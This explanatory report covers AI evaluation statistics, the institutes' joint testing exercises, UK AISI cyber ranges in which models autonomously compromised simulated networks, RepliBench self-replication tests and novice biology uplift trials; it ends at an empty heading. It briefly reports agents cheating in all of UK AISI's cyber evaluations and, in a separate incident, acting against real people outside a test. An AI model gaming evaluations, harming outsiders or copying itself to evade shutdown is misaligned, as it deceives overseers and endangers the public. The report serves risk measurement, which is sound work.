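Suppose the model in the chemistry example answers 120 of 200 questions correctly, or 60%. If the questions are independent, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%.

The model's count of 120 correct answers is exact, but its score still has a margin of error because the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about other questions of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions on a benchmark as a sample from a larger, unseen population and derives its formulas from that assumption.

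Related questions widen the interval. Suppose the 200 questions concern only 40 laboratory records, five questions on each. A model that misunderstands a record will probably get several of the questions about it wrong. If the correlation between results on the same record is 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, which is 3. The standard error rises to 6 points and the interval to about 12 points either way. If the model always got all five right or all five wrong, the 200 questions would give only as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval would be about 15 points either way.

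Comparing two models on the same questions can be more precise than these intervals suggest. Suppose a second model answers 132 of the same 200 questions correctly, or 66%. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the 6-point difference has a margin of more than 9 points and could easily be due to chance. But if the models differ on only 20 questions, of which the second gets 16 right and the first gets 4, the other 180 don't contribute to the difference, and its margin shrinks to about 4 points. The second model is then very likely better at questions of this kind.

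*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a February 2026 report from CAISI and another NIST laboratory, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

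Repeating each question shows how generalized accuracy differs from benchmark accuracy. Results vary between questions because some are harder than others, and within a question because a model may answer it correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. With n questions and K attempts at each, the squared standard error of generalized accuracy is (B + W/K)/n, where B is the variance between questions and W is the variance within a question. For benchmark accuracy, it is only W/(Kn), because the questions are fixed.

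In the chemistry example, B and W add up to 0.24. Suppose B is 0.16 and W is 0.08. One attempt per question gives standard errors of 3.5 percentage points for generalized accuracy and 2 for benchmark accuracy. Ten attempts reduce them to 2.9 and 0.6. Repeated attempts therefore make the estimate of benchmark accuracy much more precise, but improving the estimate of generalized accuracy by more than a little requires more questions.

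NIST also demonstrates a hierarchical method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a common distribution. An AI model with a 60% chance of answering an average question correctly has log-odds of 0.41. On a question one unit harder, the log-odds fall to −0.59, or a 36% chance. Because the method estimates all abilities and difficulties together, it can produce narrower intervals than simple averages. It also needs more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

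NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it found that the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST describes mixed models as an established technique in other fields, but says AI evaluators don't commonly use them. The Network's bibliography lists another framework of the same family, HiBayES.

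Tasks with the same average score can also have different patterns of failure. NIST compared two tasks on which a group of models scored about 83%: word problems about tables of penguin data, and judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. On the penguin problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, and more of the variation was between questions. On the logic task, they were more likely to get the same question right one time and wrong the next.

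The Princeton University researchers consider this distinction essential for agents. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its operator can keep those tasks away from it, but the operator can't do this if the failures are random. The researchers tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025 while accuracy rose steadily. They call the findings preliminary because the set of benchmarks was small. The severity of failures also matters to a risk assessor, but accuracy counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted production database as one error each.

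### The Network's joint exercises

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The model was convenient for a trial of the method because it was openly available. The benchmarks included GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test. SQuAD2.0 includes questions that can't be answered from the text, to check whether a model makes something up. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives the results.

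| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore AISI | 89.9, then 96.2 after corrections | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions, no written reasoning |
| UK AISI | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions, no written reasoning |
| US AISI | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning |

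The F1 score combines precision (how much of what the model answered was right) and recall (how much of the right answer it found).

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples. Their first scores still differed by 6.5 points, more than ten times the margins that the British and American teams reported. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that the gap came from differences in how they extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they set on the length of its reasoning. After Singapore's correction, the three scores were within 1.6 points of one another.

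On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately varied the prompts, and the highest and lowest scores differed by 9.4 points even though no team had made a mistake. The American team had put more work into elicitation, but the exercise can't separate the effect of its detailed instructions from that of the written reasoning. The institutes proposed reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies, which is more informative than a single score with a narrow margin.

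The American team also tested the model in 14 languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so part of the gap may come from the test. The institutes suggested writing examples in each language with the help of native speakers.

The second exercise, in February 2025, again examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The Network later included languages and cultures in its agreed principles, on the grounds that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system.

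The same three countries led the third exercise in July 2025, which tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, without the United States, but Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries.

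The 2024 figures are the clearest evidence on reproducibility. Specialists who met every week and used the same model and benchmark still got different scores at first. They could resolve the difference because they had one another's code and logs. Readers of a published score usually have neither, and they can't detect differences in method from a confidence interval, which doesn't account for them. The institutes discussed registering test designs in advance, which would at least reveal such differences before anybody sees the results.

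### Leaked questions, easy questions and wrong questions

Contamination occurs when a model has trained on a benchmark's questions or very similar ones. Suppose 40 of the 200 chemistry questions were in the training data and the model answers all 40 correctly from memory. If its true success rate on new questions is 60%, it will score 68%. Adding more questions from the same source would shrink the margin of error but not the 8-point bias.

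The institutes try to prevent models from overfitting to tests mainly by keeping the questions secret. CAISI and Scale AI did this with their chemistry benchmark, DualChem. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. Another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on blind datasets. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, specialists can submit data and developers can submit models, but nobody may use the data for training. The programme will first test models that process images and text in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

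Secret test questions may not stay secret, because an evaluator who tests a model on a provider's servers has to send the questions there, and providers differ in how long they keep data. Canada's institute recommends being open about aims and methods but withholding dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks, partly to prevent contamination.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer distinguishes between strong models because they all score near the top. A test that every model fails is equally useless for comparisons. GSM8K was close to saturation in 2024, when Llama scored about 96%. The Network knew this but used it anyway because the exercise was about procedure. In a risk assessment, a low score on a good test is some evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a saturated test can't provide that reassurance or show how much further the models' abilities go. The Network therefore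 tells evaluators of frontier models to check for saturation before they choose a benchmark.

Construct validity is harder to establish, because no statistic measures it directly. The Network asks evaluators to justify the link between the questions and the real activity, and to compare the benchmark with others meant to measure the same thing. It also warns that automation favours abilities that a machine can easily score. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can troubleshoot an experiment may instead test whether it knows a boiling point, because that is easier to mark.

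Models answer about half of DualChem's questions correctly on average, and the best reach roughly 67%. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model, but accuracy on a question set doesn't measure that. The benchmark provides better evidence about refusals. Models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

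### From a score to a probability

The Network's guidance covers how to produce a sound score but explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. NIST's draft also includes practices for statistical analysis and for qualifying the claims in a report. The institutes have not agreed on how to connect a score with a harm. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists the institutes' agreed principles and open questions, leaves open whether evaluations should use "risk models", or theories of how a measured characteristic could lead to real-world harm. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) dates the list to 13 February of that year.

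The 60% in the chemistry example is only a share of questions. A novice's chance of success could be far lower, because the novice also has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the laboratory work. It could also be higher if the novice can try many times and the hard questions concern steps that the synthesis doesn't need. The margin of 7 points also applies to the share of questions, so an assessor can't use it as the margin for a probability of harm. Estimating that probability takes a quantitative risk model.

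The institute ordered the test to decide whether to run an expensive experiment with novices, and the score can still be enough to decide that. The model answered 60% of the questions correctly, which gives the institute a good reason to run the experiment. If it had answered only 5% correctly after thorough elicitation, the experiment would have been hard to justify.

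## Simulated networks and long tasks

A model may answer questions about hacking correctly and still fail partway through an attack, because each decision depends on what the earlier ones revealed. To test whether an agent can complete an attack, UK AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the agent pursues a goal such as taking control of a protected system. The experts who built the institute's first ranges arranged the network's weaknesses into a chain of steps, starting from a point where the attacker already has access to the network.

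The agent gets tools, a goal and a budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and then works alone. UK AISI records whether it reaches the goal and how many steps it completes. Counting steps lets the institute compare models that never finish. But some steps are much harder than others, so an agent that completes half of them may have done far less than half the work.

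Evaluators also have to check how an agent reached the goal. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. (In a separate incident, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test, a problem for tests of unintended behaviour.)

### The Last Ones

One of UK AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous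 AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that UK AISI later received a version of the model from further along in its development, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

Small gains in reliability make a large difference over 32 steps. If an agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time and one failure ends the run, it finishes 19% of its runs. At 99% per step, it finishes 72%. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can retry a step and their failures aren't independent. But they show how a model can go from rarely finishing a range to usually finishing it without a large change in any single skill.

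Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. The standard error formula for question sets works badly with so few runs, so statisticians use an exact interval instead. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Its lower end is the success rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would be equally rare. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

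The two intervals overlap heavily, and the difference is not statistically significant. If the checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37 in Fisher's exact test). An 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% would require about 40 runs of each checkpoint. There is other evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before.

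More runs would narrow the intervals for this network, but they can't show how much the result would change on another company's network. Similarly, repeated attempts at a single question can't show how much results vary between questions.

The Last Ones also lacked the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-defended network, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off an alert. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once somebody had gained access to the network.

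### Zero Energy

UK AISI responded by building harder ranges. It spent five months on "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, which quotes the technical report, the network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and attack-detection software on the machines.

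An agent succeeds on the range if it obtains the administrator's credential for the research section. The designers planted no route to that credential, so there is no set series of steps to count. *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, a Spanish-language article in Diario TI, reports that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route, though it relies on another outlet for this point.

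UK AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports. GPT-6 Astra had 12 runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut one of them short.

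| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% |
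| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

A model that succeeds in all 12 runs could still have a true success rate of 74%, but the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance. It is also surprising, because GPT-5.6 Sol had done better on The Last Ones than any other model in the comparison that The Decoder describes. Success on a range with planted weaknesses was evidently a poor predictor of success on a range without them.

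GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI gave the models the objective and no hints. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

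UK AISI attached several caveats to these results:

- The models' cyber safeguards were off, so the result describes their ability and not what a user of the public versions could get them to do.
- The network had automated protection, but nobody was watching it or responding to incidents. A median run of 15 hours would have given a security team most of a day to notice something.
- One Windows protection for stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
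- The network was small, with no real users, cloud services or old systems, and most real organisations rely on cloud services.
- A misconfigured router gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials.

The router error matters most for interpreting the score. UK AISI meant to test whether a model could break into the network from outside, but ended up testing what a model could do from inside. The 12 successes are weak evidence about the part of the attack that the error let the models skip, and they can't be used to work out how often the models would have succeeded without the error. UK AISI plans to isolate the network better and test each starting position separately.

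UK AISI says the results are a minimum, because better supporting software, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could all improve them.

### How the NCSC turned the result into advice

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, argued that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he did not treat the range as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

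This judgement also relies on what the NCSC knows about real networks. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. If so, an agent that can take over Zero Energy could probably take over some of those too, provided that it gets inside and nobody stops it. The number of such networks depends on the state of British companies' security, and Haigh did not give a figure.

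Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. He also advised them to take unnecessary systems off the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, monitor continuously, and rehearse their recovery from an attack. He acknowledged that none of this was new but considered it more urgent than before. The advice doesn't depend on a precise estimate, because these measures also protect against human attackers.

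Haigh also expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match the Astra models during 2027. He based this on UK AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. The lag matters because a company can't monitor or block a model that runs on somebody else's computers. The lag may be longer for whole attacks than for short tasks. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from September 2025, although it matched the newer Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of 70 shorter tasks. UK AISI cautioned that its measurements of the lag didn't predict whether open-weight models would replicate the latest jumps in capability.

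### Time horizons

A range tests whether a model can complete one particular attack. UK AISI also estimates time horizons to track progress over several years. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes at a fixed success rate, for which UK AISI mostly uses 80%. It estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning that in its set-up the model would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

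Evaluators commonly estimate a horizon by fitting a curve in which the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount each time the task length doubles. Suppose a model succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, and its log-odds fall by 0.7 with each doubling. A success rate of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so the model reaches it on tasks about a quarter as long. Its 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is about 15 minutes. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take humans, and the model may finish an hour's human work in minutes.

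UK AISI estimates time horizons from a suite of self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting weaknesses, because it has too few ranges to fit a curve. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more.

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon had been doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raises the implied growth per year from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. UK AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

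The 4.7-month doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. UK AISI also derived a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate measurements of software tasks. However, both series depend on a small number of models, and the newest models have reached the limit of UK AISI's suite. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. If those six were a random sample of long tasks, this result would still be compatible with a success rate as low as 54% on such tasks.

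### What a doubling time can forecast

Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. An eight-hour horizon is 30 times longer, or 4.9 doublings. Starting from Sonnet 4.5, a model would reach it at the end of 2028 if the horizon doubled every eight months, or in August 2027 if it doubled every 4.7 months. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was already solving every task of eight hours or more in the suite. The comparison is crude, because it starts from a single model and ends with six tasks, but even the faster trend gave a date more than a year too late.

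Projecting such a trend forward assumes that the past pace will hold. UK AISI describes its exponential curve as an imperfect model, not a prediction or a fixed law. It adds that the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability or how the results translate to defended systems. Its forecasts for 2026 were too low even though it kept raising them through the year, according to the Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test*. A planner could reasonably use the trend to decide how soon to repeat a risk assessment, but an estimate of when a specific danger will arrive would need a much wider margin than the doubling time suggests.

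These qualifications are easily lost. DSIT's press release of December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, still referred to the duration of "some cyber tasks". In April 2026 the cabinet minister Liz Kendall wrote an open letter to business leaders. Computer Weekly's article on the letter, *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, gave UK AISI's finding as frontier capabilities doubling every four months. A doubled time horizon doesn't mean twice as many successful attacks or twice as much damage.

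### How the computing budget changes results

When UK AISI estimates time horizons, it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. The cap keeps results comparable over time, but it makes the estimates understate what models can do. For example, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once UK AISI removed the cap. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

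Other tests use much larger token budgets. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a target to find hidden text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed up to 50 million tokens on the harder ones. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI has used up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and expects performance to improve further with more.

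The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used about 29 times the 2.5-million-token cap. An evaluator who applied the cap would probably have wrongly reported, purely because of the cap, that the model couldn't solve the range. At that run's average price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $6, which is hardly a realistic limit on a criminal group or a state.

The token budget can also distort the trend. Recent models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens, so a low cap hides part of the improvement between them. UK AISI reported in the summer of 2026 that raising caps changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. A doubling time therefore depends on the evaluator's settings as well as on the models. For The Last Ones, UK AISI avoids choosing a single cap by plotting the average number of steps completed at each level of token use. An assessor can then look up the result at the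 budget that fits the attacker in the threat model.

### Self-replication

Long tasks also matter for risks that don't involve a human attacker. An agent that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there would be much harder for its operator to shut down. UK AISI tests for this ability with RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark that splits replication into parts, such as obtaining computing power, copying the model's files and keeping the copy running.

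Models' success rate on UK AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. That rate is for separate tasks. If replication took four stages and an agent had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The figure could be higher if the agent can retry, or lower if it faces real security checks.

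According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, UK AISI judged that these early signs of autonomy had appeared only in tightly controlled experiments. None of the models had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The replication tests measured capability, not propensity. The judgement predates Mythos Preview and the Astra models.

### From a solved range to a real attack

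UK AISI's ranges have mainly tested whether an agent that already has access to a network can take control of it while nobody is defending it, which is only one stage of a cyberattack. A 100% success rate on Zero Energy is therefore not an estimate of the probability that an attack on a company succeeds.

A range result can still change that estimate. Suppose an attacker has a cooperative model, gets into one network in ten, and evades the defenders half the time. If the model takes control in 30% of the remaining cases, the attack succeeds 1.5% of the time. If it takes control in 90%, the attack succeeds 4.5% of the time. In this invented example, a better range result triples the probability of a successful attack but leaves it low. An assessor who knows little about the other links can therefore say more about the change in risk than about its size. Even that assumes the other links stay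 the same, but defenders may patch faster and the same model may also get better at breaking in.

Ranges provide much less evidence about damage. A Zero Energy run ends when the agent obtains a credential, before anyone has stolen research or stopped a company from working. However, the cost and duration of a run help indicate how many attacks someone could attempt. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts, and an attacker could run many of them at once without recruiting more skilled people.

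Similarly, the NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. It has also seen a marked rise in real AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Those attackers exploited weaknesses that were already known, but their attempts were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before.

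## Experiments with human participants

In many threat models, a person does the work with a model's help. Evaluators measure how much the model helps in experiments called uplift studies. UK AISI commissioned one from the research organisation RAND to measure how AI access affects what lower-skilled cyber attackers can do. According to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

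### How an uplift study works

When an institute tests whether a model helps novices in a biology laboratory, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without it. If participants could choose, the most motivated ones might choose the model, and they would probably do better anyway. With random assignment, the groups differ only in access to the model and by chance, and the chance differences shrink as the groups grow.

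The control group gets the tools people would use without AI, usually an internet connection. Researchers have to keep this group from using AI, which takes some effort now that search engines show AI summaries above their results.

The researchers choose the main outcome before they see any results, and usually register it publicly. Otherwise they could measure many things and report whichever came out best. If a model has no effect and researchers make ten independent comparisons, there is a 40% chance that at least one will reach the usual 5% threshold of significance. Graders should not know which group a participant was in, because someone who expects the model to help may mark its users more generously.

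Such a trial measures uplift only on the task participants performed. No ethics board would let novices make a real weapon, so they perform a harmless proxy task that requires some of the same skills. Uplift on the real task may be larger or smaller. The trial also leaves out other steps of an attack, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection.

### The novice laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind up to that time. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-six had only the internet, while the other 77 also had frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers that block dangerous exchanges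 turned off.

Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. Together, the five tasks imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. After the trial, the team lowered the success threshold for virus production because participants had received only small amounts of one material. Changing a threshold after a trial is normally a warning sign, but the team did so before the analysts knew who had used AI.

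Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the individual tasks. (Active Site is the American research nonprofit that ran the trial.)

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
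| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

On the main outcome, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

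The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference in cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of the internet group, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out, so this comparison loses some of the benefit of random assignment. The researchers also did not correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

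Because so few people completed the harder tasks, the researchers afterwards fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model allows for differences in skill between participants and treats the tasks as related, so results from the other tasks inform the estimate for a task with few successes. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The estimate is for a single task, not the whole process of making a virus.

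The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These results are not independent, because the same people attempted the steps and anyone who failed early could not reach the later ones.

### Who ran the trial and who paid for it

Luca Righetti of METR was one of the trial's two senior authors. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, funded the trial along with two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Staff at several AI companies, including the three that made the models, also helped with design and operations. The industry therefore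 had an interest in the result, but advance registration and blind assessment made it hard for anyone to distort.

No institute ran or funded the trial. The closest link is through Alex Anwyl-Irvine, who sat on the advisory board and is also an author of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025). Hong and colleagues list the board's members without their employers, so his membership doesn't show that UK AISI took part as an organisation. The trial also drew its random numbers from a public NIST service, but that doesn't count as NIST taking part.

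### Why so few successes settle so little

The team expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks, which was the study's main outcome. Having 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large 90% of the time. Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three tasks, and more than four-fifths failed at cloning or at virus production.

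With so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If AI had doubled the completion rate, the expected result would have been about ten successes in the AI group and five in the internet group, which would not have been significant (p ≈ 0.14 in the team's one-sided test). The AI group would have needed 13 successes for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

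A study would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. Researchers could instead measure an easier outcome. About 62% of all participants succeeded at cell culture, so that task gives better evidence of whether AI helps, but growing cells is much further from causing harm than completing the whole sequence.

Even a precise null result for these models would not rule out an effect from newer ones. The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, and participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in its last few weeks. No participant used a model comparable to those that solved Zero Energy in 2026. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people may get better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

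The internet group's result should stay useful for longer, because later trials can measure newer models against it. It shows that about 7% of such novices could complete the core tasks in eight weeks without AI, a figure on which experts had disagreed. However, a large uplift in a later trial would not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

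### UK AISI's chemistry and biology findings

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is more worrying. In one experiment, non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with frontier models as for people with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute scores AI-written protocols on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacks an essential component. It had some of these protocols tested in a laboratory to check the scores. It did not publish the number of participants or the share of each group that succeeded.

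The result is hard to interpret without those shares because it compares odds (successes divided by failures), not probabilities. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, their odds were 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives the AI group odds of 1.175, which means 54% of them succeeded, 2.7 times the internet group's rate. If half of the internet group succeeded, the same odds ratio gives the AI group a success rate of 82%, about 1.6 times as high. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI makes success "almost five times more likely", which is roughly right only if very few people succeeded without it. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between studies. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group's success rate at cell culture was 1.25 times the internet group's, but its odds were 1.8 times as high.

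The best models scored up to 60% higher than experts with doctorates on UK AISI's open-ended biology questions, and almost 90% higher on its questions about troubleshooting experiments. These percentages are relative to the experts' scores of 38% and 44%, so the models scored about 61% and 83%.

UK AISI also says, without giving figures, that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a language model. This is evidence of uplift only if a control group did worse. Novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but this may be because persistent people both ask more questions and do better work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, heavier users of the models did not do significantly better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues group UK AISI's laboratory studies with earlier work that had at most ten participants, lasted a short time,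 or both. Another such pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave volunteers with no laboratory experience access to either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1.

### Why protocols, questions and bench work disagree

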